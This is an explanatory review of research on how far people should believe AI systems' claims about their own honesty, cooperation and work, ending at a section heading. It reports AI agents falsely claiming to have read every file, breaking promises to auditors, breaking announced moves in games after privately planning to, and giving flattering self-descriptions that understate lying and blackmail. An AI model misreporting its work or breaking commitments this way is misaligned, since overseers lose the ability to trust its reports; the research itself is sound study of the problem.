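# How people judge AI systems' claims to be honest and cooperative

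## What does it mean to trust an AI's account of itself the right amount?

AI systems built on large language models, such as chatbots and coding assistants, often make self-reports, which are statements about their own conduct, dispositions, values or intentions. For example, they report what they did on a task, describe their character or say what they will do next. People have to decide how far to believe these self-reports. Research on this decision takes much of its vocabulary from psychology and from older research on how operators come to rely on automated machinery.

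Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a system that works through a task with software tools, for a security review of its billing service. The code has 100 files, and the agent returns a one-page brief that includes the sentence "I read every file." An evaluator, the person who judges the system's output or conduct, has to decide whether to sign off. If the agent did read every file, the lack of any warning about stored card numbers is somewhat reassuring, but if it didn't, there may be a flaw in a file it never opened. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave this review and four like it to twelve models and compared the final reports with the logs. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 52.8% of those incomplete runs it still claimed to have covered everything. The evaluator therefore has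 reason to doubt the sentence, but she would be wrong to dismiss it outright, because in about a third of the runs the agent had at least looked into every file.

### What an AI can report about itself

When an agent says "I read every file", it is describing its past conduct, and a record can settle whether the claim is true. The software that runs the agent logs each file the agent opens, whatever the agent later writes. A false report of this kind need not be a lie. Smyth and colleagues count a final response as overclaiming when the agent's own transcript contradicts it, and they infer nothing about intent. However, someone has to check the record. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of the failures that users of such agents describe, one user reports finding out only later that the agent had not updated one of 15 files, despite saying it had.

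An AI system that says "I am honest" is describing a disposition, which no log entry records. The claim covers behaviour across many situations, most of which have not come up yet, so one episode can count against it without settling whether it is true. The same applies to a claim to be cooperative, meaning that the system tends to act for a shared goal, keep agreements and follow legitimate instructions even when doing otherwise would benefit it. A system that follows instructions when it has no incentive to do otherwise has given very little evidence of that tendency.

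A promise concerns future action, so it can't be checked when it is made. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes an auditor who tells an AI assistant to open each file individually, without scripts. The assistant agrees, then summarises all fifty files in a single batched call. A minute later, anyone with access to the log could check whether it had kept its promise. In practice, one statement can combine several kinds of claim. "I read every file carefully, as I always do" reports both an act and a disposition, and an evaluator who verifies the act may accept the disposition without checking it.

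### Trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour

The word "trust" covers several different things. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological literature, distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness, which depends on its objective characteristics, from its perceived trustworthiness, which is someone's impression of it. Perceived trustworthiness feeds attitudinal trust, a willingness to rely on the system under uncertainty, which may then lead to trusting behaviour. In the billing case, actual trustworthiness is how thoroughly the agent reads, perceived trustworthiness is how thoroughly the evaluator thinks it reads, attitudinal trust is her willingness to depend on it, and trusting behaviour is signing the review. Each of these can fail to follow from the one before. An engineer can make a system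 more reliable without changing the user's impression of it, because that impression often comes from cues that have little to do with reliability.

Everett and colleagues also separate performance trust, which concerns a system's ability and reliability, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and follows moral norms. Moral trust requires only that people judge the system in those terms, whether or not it has anything like good will. A system can deserve one kind of trust without the other. The evaluator of the billing review needs both, because a false "I read every file" might come from an agent that lost track of its work or from one that learned in training to claim completion regardless. Those faults call for different remedies, and people may find them hard to tell apart. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026),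 the assistant's false answers all came from the researchers' instructions, but even participants who had learned when to follow it were unsure whether those answers came from malicious instruction or honest error.

Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in AI at all, because they think trust presupposes a trustee with motives and commitments. On their view, a person can rely on an AI system, as on a chair, but cannot trust it. Everett and colleagues leave that argument open but point out that people treat AI systems as things one can trust anyway. Participants in one preprint found "I trust the AI" a natural thing to say and "I trust the moon" an odd one. In a related objection, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) draw on African communitarian ethics in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* to argue that trust is a moral relationship that cannot be reduced to a probabilistic expectation, and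 that talk of trustworthy machines can hide the responsibilities of the people who build them. They are right about responsibility, since a company answers for what its product tells customers. But we can ask whether an evaluator believes a particular sentence, and whether the sentence is true, on either view of trust, and a probability is enough for those questions.

### How researchers measure trust

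Researchers most often measure trust with questionnaires. On one widely used 12-item scale, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "The system is reliable", "The system has integrity" and "The system is deceptive". This scale combines performance and morality into one score, while a newer 16-item scale has separate scores for reliability, capability, sincerity and ethicality. Separate scores are important for studying trust in an AI's account of itself, because a high total on the older scale could mean that people think the system is competent but have no view on its honesty.

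Other researchers measure trust with the trust game from experimental economics, in which one player sends money to a second player, who decides how much to return. When the second player is an AI, the amount the human risks serves as a measure of trust. The amount the AI returns is harder to interpret as a measure of trustworthiness because, as Everett and colleagues caution, an AI is unlikely to value money as a person does.

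A third method is advice-taking, in which participants answer a question, see the AI's answer and may then revise their own. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe two common scores. The switch percentage is the share of trials in which participants switch from their first answer to the AI's. The agreement percentage is the share in which they follow the AI when it is right or reject its answer when it is wrong. Their review covers 65 papers up to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. About 40% measured trust as a belief, about 26% measured it through behaviour, and another 20% or so did both.

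Studies that measure both how much people say they trust a system and how much they rely on it often find that the two differ. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* participants rated one bad assistant's reliability at 2.5 on a 7-point scale but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, found students who said they had little trust in AI, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. The students thought highly of human experts but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people say they trust a system but then do not use it, perhaps because the risk seems high.

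One reason for the mismatch is that trust ratings and reliance measure different things. A rating captures a broad impression of a system, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) puts it, while people decide case by case whether to rely on it. The students' accounts suggest that effort and embarrassment also affect reliance. The correlation between ratings and reliance can even change sign. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who rated the AI as more trustworthy followed its advice more often overall (r = 0.425), but the correlation was negative in the three explanation conditions with separate figures, significantly so in two. A high rating or a followed recommendation therefore does not show that someone believed a particular statement the AI made about itself. The narrower quantity of interest is how likely the evaluator thinks that statement is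 to be true.

### Calibration, over-trust and under-trust

John Lee and Katrina See, in their work on automation, gave the name "trust calibration" to the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's trustworthiness, according to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024). Calibrated trust rises and falls with how trustworthy the system is. If one treats both trust and trustworthiness as yes-or-no matters, there are four possible outcomes. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, draw a similar matrix after Lee and See. Here it is for the file review:

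| | The system is trustworthy | The system is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **The evaluator trusts it** | Appropriate trust: she accepts a complete review | Over-trust: she signs off on files that nobody read |
| **The evaluator does not trust it** | Under-trust: she rejects or repeats sound work | Appropriate distrust: she checks the log or sends the review back |

Haritz and colleagues stress that both errors do harm. Over-trust exposes people to preventable harm. Under-trust deprives them of the benefits of a sound system, which in medicine can also injure patients. An evaluator may also reach the right judgment for a bad reason, such as trusting a sound system because the brief was well written. That evaluator would have believed a false report just as readily if it were written as well. Researchers reserve the term "warranted trust" for trust that is caused by the system's trustworthiness.

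The table is too coarse for most purposes, since people believe things to a degree. Mehrotra and colleagues record a finer definition from the literature: trust in a system is appropriate when the likelihood that a person gives to the system's meeting an agreed requirement equals the likelihood that it will meet it. From there a measure follows directly:

over-trust = believed probability − true probability

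If an evaluator is 90% sure that an agent's report "I read every file" is true, but similar reports from this agent on similar tasks are true 60% of the time, her over-trust is 30 percentage points. If her confidence were below 60%, she would be under-trusting the report. The "true probability" is a frequency over comparable cases, because any single report is either true or false. So even a perfectly calibrated evaluator will believe some false reports, and one mistake doesn't prove over-trust.

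Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, doubt that the idea of calibrated trust applies as widely as its users assume. Calibration requires a way to tell whether an output is correct, and a standard that doesn't change while the person uses the system. Many real decisions have neither, and an AI may change the preferences by which a person judges it. In their example, a hiker follows sound advice about the shorter path, finds no shelter from a storm on it and gets hurt. We learn little about whether she decided well from knowing whether she trusted the tool the right amount. The objection applies much more to some self-reports than to others. A log can show whether an AI read every file, but to test the claim "I am honest", somebody must first choose which behaviour counts as honest and in which situations to test it, and any figure for over-trust then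 depends on that choice.

### How much a claim should move belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a claim should produce. Odds are the probability that something is so, divided by the probability that it is not. For an AI system that may or may not be cooperative, and that claims to be:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(claim if cooperative) / P(claim if not cooperative)

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator starts out 70% confident that a system is cooperative, which makes the prior odds 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33. In this example, 99% of cooperative systems and 95% of uncooperative ones say they are cooperative, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 2.43, a probability of 70.9%, so the system's claim should raise her confidence by less than one percentage point.

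If the evaluator assumes that only half of uncooperative systems would make such a claim, perhaps because she thinks bad actors hesitate to lie outright, her ratio is 0.99 / 0.50, or 1.98. Her posterior odds are then 4.62, which is a probability of 82.2%, so she over-trusts the system by 11.3 percentage points. Her prior is sensible and her arithmetic is correct. The entire error comes from her estimate of how often an uncooperative system would make the same claim.

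An evaluator can also make the same mistake in the opposite direction. If she is suspicious, she might treat professions of good faith as a warning sign and assume that 99% of uncooperative systems make them but only 70% of cooperative ones do. Her estimate that the system is cooperative then falls to 62.3%, which is 8.6 points lower than the true rates justify. Silence, however, would be informative in this invented population, because only 1% of cooperative systems fail to make the claim, compared with 5% of uncooperative ones. If a system keeps quiet, her estimate should fall from 70% to 31.8%.

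Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody is bound by it. Cheap talk can still inform when both sides want the same thing. Friends who hope to meet, for example, have no reason to name the wrong café. But when a sender gains from being believed whatever the truth is, good and bad senders have equal reason to send the same message, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule moves towards one and the message provides little evidence. An AI's claim that "I am cooperative" fits this description closely, while "I read every file" fits it only as long as nobody checks the log, because an evaluator who checks and marks down false reports gives the AI a reason not to make them.

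### Who the evaluators are

Some evaluators are paid raters who judge a model's answers during training, and others are auditors who examine a finished model. Researchers also put study participants in these roles. In the usual training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict many such choices, then adjusts the original model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters' beliefs therefore affect what the model learns. If raters prefer a report that claims full coverage to one that admits a gap, training favours the claim. Smyth and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. Shin similarly attributes broken promises to raters scoring the text without seeing the tool calls. Evaluation also informs judgements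 about finished models. Developers publish test results in documents called system cards, and Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models now include scores for false completion claims.

Human reading is slow and expensive, so developers and researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that rates the output of AI systems. Smyth and colleagues used one to sort reports into honest admissions, silent omissions and false claims of completeness. They gave it the agent's written work and a list, computed from the log, of the files whose contents had reached the agent, so the judge did not have to rely on the agent's account alone.

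## How accurate are AI systems' statements about their own behaviour?

To decide how much to trust self-reports, an evaluator needs to know how often they are true. She can check "I read every file" against logs, but not "I am honest" or "I wouldn't give in to pressure", so researchers measure how a model behaves in many situations and compare the results with what it says about itself. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that questionnaires could give developers an easy way to anticipate how a model will behave, but only if the answers are informative.

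Researchers can test whether a model can tell in which situations it is more likely to misbehave. They can also compare models, testing whether those that describe themselves as more cautious, for example, really are. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared each model's statements about its own behaviour with how that model behaved. They used nine behavioural evaluations, including tests of lying under pressure, demographic bias, misuse of tools and breaches of company policy. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each frontier model with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made twelve model entries in total.

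Blandfort and Pawar divided each evaluation into conditions and measured a rate for each. In the test of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, each condition is an academic subject. The model answers multiple-choice questions, the user insists that a different option is correct, and the rate is the share of correct answers that the model then abandons. They also asked each model to predict its rates, and computed the correlation r between the predicted and measured rates. An r of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the behaviour, and 0 means they are unrelated.

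When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves were close to useless, correlating with their actual behaviour at an average of r = +0.04. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would abandon 0% of its correct answers in every subject. The average rose to +0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, still less than a third of the highest correlation possible given measurement noise.

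A positive correlation of this kind may reflect general knowledge about AI assistants rather than self-knowledge. Suppose a model correctly predicts that it will give in more often on philosophy questions than on arithmetic. If most AI assistants give in more often on philosophy, the model could have predicted this without knowing anything specific about itself. To test for self-knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar also asked the same models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". If a model has specific knowledge of itself, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about agents in general. They also checked how well each model's behaviour matched what the other models said about themselves.

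| What the models saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models, asked about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than either alternative. With the exact items, the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error, so the safe conclusion is that removing the self from the question did not reduce accuracy. Each model's answers also fitted the behaviour of other models almost as well as its own (+0.25 against +0.27). When the researchers supplied a model's measured record on other conditions, an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, used it to predict the model's behaviour better than the model itself did (+0.28 against +0.19). The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the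 other models in the study (+0.53), which required no questions to any model.

When models could see the exact test items, the question about the model itself predicted results better than the generic question on three of the nine evaluations. On a test of academic knowledge, the margin was tiny (a correlation of +0.43 against +0.40). It was larger on two evaluations in which an airline booking agent must follow a policy of about 1,300 words while a simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. The correlations there were +0.11 against −0.09 for breaches of the policy, and +0.22 against +0.02 for handing the customer over to a human. Models differ a lot on the airline tasks, so self-knowledge would help most there. But each correlation rests on only seven conditions per model, and Blandfort and Pawar found no stable pattern of this sort across evaluations.

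Asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, did consistently make their answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, the predicted rates were 15 percentage points lower when the question named the model. The difference was 9 points when the models were shown the exact test items. Naming the model raised the predicted score on the test of academic knowledge, where a high score is good, so the models were not just giving lower numbers for themselves. In a set of scenarios that tempt the model to commit blackmail or leak secrets, models predicted almost exactly 0% for themselves even when they could see the complete scenario. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison of the two framings after seeing the test results and call it descriptive. However, they had predicted in advance that self-reports would understate harmful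 behaviour, and the results supported this.

If a model estimates that it would lie under pressure in 5% of cases, but that AI agents in general would do so in 20%, then 20% is the better starting point for an evaluator's estimate of how often that model would lie. Measurements of similar models are better still.

The correlation of r = +0.04 measures how well a model's self-reports distinguish the situations where it behaves worse from those where it behaves better, not the percentage of self-reports that are true. A model that almost never lies, and says so, gives no variation to predict, so the researchers excluded such cases. This affected the frontier models most, because several never misbehaved in some of the agentic tests. They may also have recognised that they were being tested, which the researchers could not detect. Where a comparison was possible, the frontier models' self-reports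 were not detectably more accurate than those of the smaller models, although the interval was too wide to rule out a small improvement.

### Do models that claim a trait have more of it?

Psychologists often measure people's traits with questionnaires, and many researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models. The answers tend to predict the models' behaviour poorly, possibly because the questions concern human traits such as extraversion, which may not describe how models differ. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this explanation with 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave every item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. Five traits emerged from the answers: responsiveness, deference, guardedness,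 boldness and verbosity.

Contreras then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to 20 ordinary user requests. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses for the five traits, and three LLM judges rated the full set. If self-reports are accurate, people should give higher guardedness ratings to models that describe themselves as more guarded. Averaged over the five traits, self-reports correlated with human ratings at only .09 (95% interval −.07 to .18). The human ratings correlated at .51 with those of the LLM judges, so they were not just noise.

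Guardedness, meaning caution and a readiness to refuse, is the most informative case. Human ratings were more reliable for this trait than for any other, yet their correlation with the models' self-reports was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself a little below average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above. The models described themselves very consistently, but an evaluator evidently can't infer much about accuracy from that consistency.

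Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of .40. The human ratings of this trait were fairly unreliable, so that is about 71% of the highest correlation the measurements could have shown. The trait covers preambles, disclaimers and unrequested offers of help more than length as such, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a response (r = .12). Self-reports of guardedness failed even though people observed it more reliably than verbosity, so models do not report accurately on every trait that is easy to observe. Contreras suggests that training rewards caution more than brevity, so that models describe themselves as careful whether or not they are. The exception for verbosity is uncertain, since the interval runs from −.18 to .70, and he estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models.

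Models' self-reports of responsiveness, a broad trait that covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, correlated at .53 with LLM judges' ratings but at only .18 with human ratings. A developer who used LLM judges in place of human raters would conclude that the models describe themselves fairly well, but the human ratings do not support that conclusion. Differences in length and formatting did not explain the agreement between self-reports and judges. Contreras suggests that the models and the judges may share a bias that people lack.

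This evidence is weaker than the main finding. The difference between .53 and .18 was significant in a single test (p = .04), with no correction for multiple tests, on the trait where self-reports and judges agreed most. Five independent tests on pure noise would produce at least one result significant at the 5% level about 23% of the time. The human ratings were also noisier than the judges' ratings, although correcting for unreliability raises the human correlation only to .26. With 25 models, several from the same developers, Contreras cannot rule out that human ratings, judges' ratings and self-reports all measure the same trait with different amounts of error.

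When he measured the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of the questionnaire's direct statements, the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (r = −.07). Models may answer surveys in a way that has little to do with how they answer users, in which case part of the gap comes from the survey format. Either way, an evaluator who wants to know how a model will treat users has reason to distrust its survey answers.

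*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compares what 24 models say about their altruism, a trait close to cooperation, with the choices they make. Each model answered 15 questions about its altruism and made 17 forced choices between a selfish and a generous option, such as keeping $100 or donating it. The models averaged 77.5% on the questionnaire and picked the generous option 65.6% of the time. Grok 4 Fast had the widest gap, at 89% against 56%. The correlation between the two scores was .36, which was not statistically significant and is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

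The two percentages behind the 12-point gap, which Andric interprets as overestimation, measure different things. The first is an average rating on a seven-point scale, rescaled to 0–100, and the second is a share of choices. A model that agrees strongly with "I am generous" has not predicted how often it will donate, and a different set of dilemmas could have widened or closed the gap. The models were also advising an imaginary friend, so their own interests were not at stake. Blandfort and Pawar's evidence of flattery is stronger because they had models predict rates on the same scale as the behaviour and compared two versions of the same question.

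### Stated and actual cooperation

Blandfort and Pawar's airline tests cover one part of cooperativeness, following legitimate instructions under pressure, although they did not set out to measure cooperativeness itself. Contreras's traits do not include it. Games in which a model announces a move and then makes one provide more direct evidence. In the diner's dilemma, for instance, a group splits the bill equally, so each member gains by ordering an expensive meal, but everyone is better off if they all order cheap ones.

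Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models one-off decisions in six such games. The models departed from their announced moves in 56.6% of scenarios, usually without mentioning in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same incentives to break them. The experiment therefore measures how often a model keeps a commitment attributed to it, and can't show whether the model's own statements are accurate.

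The same group let the models write their own announcements in a second experiment. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put five copies of a model in a group and had them play each game for ten rounds. In every round, each copy wrote a private plan, announced a move publicly and then chose one. How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
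|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the time the AI system had already written in its private plan that it intended to do something else. Experience also mattered in the diner's dilemma, where Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second, after it had seen the results.

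These figures make it hard to say how far to trust a promise by Llama 4 Maverick. Its highest rate of broken promises came in a game with two moves, so an observer who knew the pattern could have predicted its behaviour almost perfectly by expecting the opposite of what it announced. Breaking a promise also did not always hurt the group. In the diner's dilemma, Llama announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones. It broke 98.4% of its announcements, yet its groups earned nearly as much as they would have if everyone had ordered cheaply. An AI system can therefore cooperate without keeping its word, so evidence about its honesty is not automatically evidence about its cooperation, or the reverse.

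In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a study of a game in which players contribute tokens to a common pot, Grok was uncooperative but rarely deceptive. It cooperated in only 16% of cases when it played without communication or a manager, and its deception rate was 0.9%. Qwen contributed nothing in those conditions. When the models could send messages, Qwen made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them, far more than any other model, though it still kept most of them. The study describes the models as if each had a settled character, such as the honest defector or the liar, but Shi and colleagues' results suggest that such labels may not apply in another game.

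Some false statements about cooperation don't involve a broken intention. *From Apology to Action* (2026) reports one trial in which Claude proposed that both sides cooperate and then defected while its partner cooperated, and another in which Claude described mutual defection as cooperation, apparently confusing the two options. These are selected examples and do not show how often either happens. *Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with promises that a system has no means of keeping, for example when an assistant without memory between conversations promises to remember something. Because such a promise is empty from the start, watching for a later change of mind would not expose the problem.

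In all of these games, models play other models or respond to announcements that researchers supply. A model may treat a promise to a person differently.

### When self-reports carry information

Several studies report that models' stated preferences predict their behaviour, at least in particular settings. Blandfort and Pawar cite five of them. In one, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a model's preferences among entities carry over to its donation advice, refusals and task performance. In another, the blog post *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) ranked each model's values from its answers to a large set of chat questions. The ranking sometimes predicted behaviour on new questions, but not consistently, and only in settings unrelated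 to safety. An automatic grader inferred the values from how the models answered, so the study is closer to predicting behaviour from other behaviour than from self-description.

Results from economic games also suggest that behaviour is the better guide. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) measured models' preferences with 15 standard tests from behavioural economics, then had the models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from one game helped predict play in the others. The models were told to act as characters with given priorities, so the result may not describe their default behaviour.

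Models' answers also depend on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual forced choice between two options does not isolate a model's genuine preferences, and that the measured gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on the method. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models asked in which of two situations they would be more likely to misbehave did better (+0.22) than models asked to name a rate (+0.04). Comparisons may help because they don't require the model to admit to a particular level of bad behaviour.

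There is also some evidence that models have knowledge specific to themselves. When Blandfort and Pawar controlled for what other models' behaviour could predict, a model's predictions about itself, made with the exact items in view, still correlated weakly with its behaviour (a partial correlation of +0.12), although part of this could come from reading the items well. Training four models on records of their own behaviour helped them predict it better, but it also changed the behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. The improvement did not extend to other kinds of behaviour.

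The positive and negative findings conflict less than they seem to, because the positive studies did not include a control like the question about AI agents in general. A stated preference can predict behaviour simply because most models share both the preference and the behaviour. Such a generic answer may help an evaluator who wants a rough idea of where an ordinary assistant is likely to fail. It won't help her choose between two models or find out whether one is unusually dishonest, because an honest model and a dishonest one could give the same answer.

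### Why training could favour flattering self-descriptions

Blandfort and Pawar, Contreras, and Andric all suggest that training produces this pattern. Their suggestions are compatible but remain a hypothesis, because none of the three compared a model's self-descriptions and behaviour before and after preference training.

On this account, a model first acquires a general picture of AI assistants from its training text, much of which discusses them. Raters then compare its answers. Suppose one answer to "Would you lie to a user?" is a plain no, and another admits that the model sometimes lies under pressure. The rater has no record of how often the model lies, so she will probably prefer the first. Her preference rewards the denial whether the model lies often or hardly ever. If nothing else in training penalises a mismatch between description and behaviour, both kinds of model end up making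 the same claim. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule then stays close to one, which means the claim is little evidence that a model is honest.

Models' choices about which qualities to improve are consistent with this account. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve, covering every pairing of 32 qualities. Honesty won 84.3% of its comparisons, more than any other quality, and helpfulness and fairness also ranked near the top. This is roughly what one would expect from systems that developers train to be helpful, honest and harmless. Yazan did not measure behaviour, and for two of the models, nearly half of the clear choices changed when the two options swapped places.

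Other explanations are possible. Andric mentions that models may tend to agree with positive statements about themselves, and they might learn a flattering self-description from text about AI, without any influence from raters. A model might also conceal what it could report accurately. Blandfort and Pawar looked for concealment with a technique from survey research, in which the model says how many items on a list it would do without saying which. If the models had been hiding accurate knowledge, this should have revealed some of it, but the resulting predictions were no better than chance. The researchers still do not rule out strategic misreporting.

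Not every model overstates its altruism. In Andric's data, Llama 3.1 8B rated its altruism at 45% but chose the generous option 62% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also underrated itself slightly. An evaluator who lowered every model's self-rating by the average overstatement would have trusted both models too little.

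## Why would people read an AI's self-description as they read a person's?

When a colleague says "I read every file", most people believe her, and they are usually right to, because she remembers what she read and would be embarrassed to be caught lying. An AI agent can produce the same sentence without remembering what it read or being embarrassed by a lie. Blandfort and Pawar's results, and those of Contreras, also suggest that a model's description of its own character is poor evidence of how it behaves. An evaluator who trusts the agent's sentence as she would a colleague's will therefore make mistakes.

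Researchers have described three habits that could lead people to read an AI's self-description as they read a person's. People may believe whatever they have no particular reason to doubt. They may respond socially to anything that uses language, whether or not they think it has a mind. Or they may see a system behave like a person in one respect and assume that it resembles a person in others. Experiments with AI systems are relevant to all three habits, but most of the experiments concern statements about the outside world, not an AI's statements about itself.

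### Believing unless something prompts doubt

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and that they believe others unless something triggers suspicion. By default, a listener accepts a statement without weighing its credibility, because the thought that it might be false never comes to mind. Hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from third parties can all trigger suspicion.

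Levine developed the theory to explain research on deception between people. *When to believe lies* describes hundreds of experiments in which researchers asked participants to sort true statements from false ones. The participants believed more often than they doubted, even though the researchers had told them to expect some lies.

If people also believe AI systems by default, an evaluator who finds "I read every file" in a tidy brief will accept it, whether or not it is true, until something in the brief looks wrong or somebody warns her. The user in *Babysitting AI Agents* who discovered only later that a file had been skipped seems to have believed the agent in this way.

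Levine thinks the default serves people well because communication would stall if listeners had to vet every sentence, and because most people are honest most of the time. Levine (2021) writes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that accuracy in the default state depends on whether the messages are true. If 95% of what someone hears is true, she will be right 95% of the time by believing all of it. Listeners who try to spot lies in real time average only 54% in experiments, so scrutiny of that kind would rarely improve on simple belief.

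The same calculation gives a very different answer for the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied. On their figures, about 36% of all runs ended in a false claim of full coverage, and at most 32% could have ended in a true one. An evaluator who believed every such claim would therefore have been right at most 47% of the time, even though believing what people report works well among colleagues. Other kinds of report may be true far more often.

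Even among people, the claim that lying is rare needs some qualification. *A few prolific liars in Japan* recounts a diary study in which college students told an average of 1.96 lies a day and non-students 0.97. According to Levine's theory, these averages are misleading because most people lie infrequently and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. If so, a person can believe everyone she meets and be right about nearly all of them, and each prolific liar can deceive only so many people.

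This reassurance does not carry over to language models. A single model may talk to millions of people, so if it often makes false claims about its work, all of its users are dealing with the same prolific liar. A model is also harder to classify as honest or dishonest if how often it keeps its word depends on the game, as Shi and colleagues found. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) gives some evidence that models mislead people without being told to. Across its tasks, models under default prompts averaged 0.41 on belief misalignment, which measures how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth after a dialogue. The score varied with the task and is not the share of statements that were lies, so it gives no base rate for false self-reports, but it does make it unsafe to assume that models rarely mislead people.

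Honest people are usually accurate about what they have recently done. If an honest colleague says she read a file, she almost certainly did. A model can give a false report without lying, so an evaluator who rightly concludes that the model is not lying still does not know whether it read the files.

People who lie also face consequences. An essay about ChatGPT in The Conversation explains this with the assurance theory of testimony, a view in philosophy on which a speaker who tells you that it is raining takes responsibility for its being true. In effect, she offers a guarantee, which gives you a reason to believe her. If you learn that she was guessing, you can feel let down even if she guessed correctly. A chatbot can produce the same sentence, but no one takes responsibility for it in the way a speaker does. The developer may lose customers over false reports, and training could penalise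 them, but a false report has neither consequence if nobody notices it.

Some psychologists doubt that belief is a default. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare Levine's theory with the adaptive lie detector account, which holds that people weigh whatever information they have by how diagnostic it seems to them, and use the same process whether they end up believing or disbelieving. The two theories would make different predictions about an evaluator who has heard that chatbots make things up but sees nothing wrong with the brief in front of her. The adaptive account would predict that her general knowledge lowers her confidence in every report, while Levine's theory would predict that it makes no difference unless something brings it to mind as she reads.

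In one experiment, participants rated the accuracy of statements written by people and by ChatGPT, none of which concerned the AI itself. According to the abstract, reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Do people trust humans more than Chat GPT?* (2023), participants who did not know the author placed more trust in statements they believed a person had written, while those who knew were equally sceptical of both. This suggests that the label "written by AI" does not by itself make people more suspicious than the label "written by a person". But asking people to rate accuracy already raises the possibility of error, so the experiment cannot show how they treat statements when nobody asks them to judge.

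People also resist AI judgments. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 participants ten written accounts of events such as car accidents, each with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector. The detector was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other. Participants followed the more accurate detector more, but the more confident the AI was, the more they departed from its verdict, especially when it judged the account to be a lie. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people's default assumption that others are telling the truth and the social cost of calling someone a liar, and partly to people overestimating their own ability to detect lies.

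In that experiment, participants chose between two sources, and the default favoured the human one. An AI's report on its own work usually contradicts nobody, so an evaluator can accept it without accusing anyone. Accusing the AI may even feel awkward if people respond to it socially.

### Responding socially to a machine

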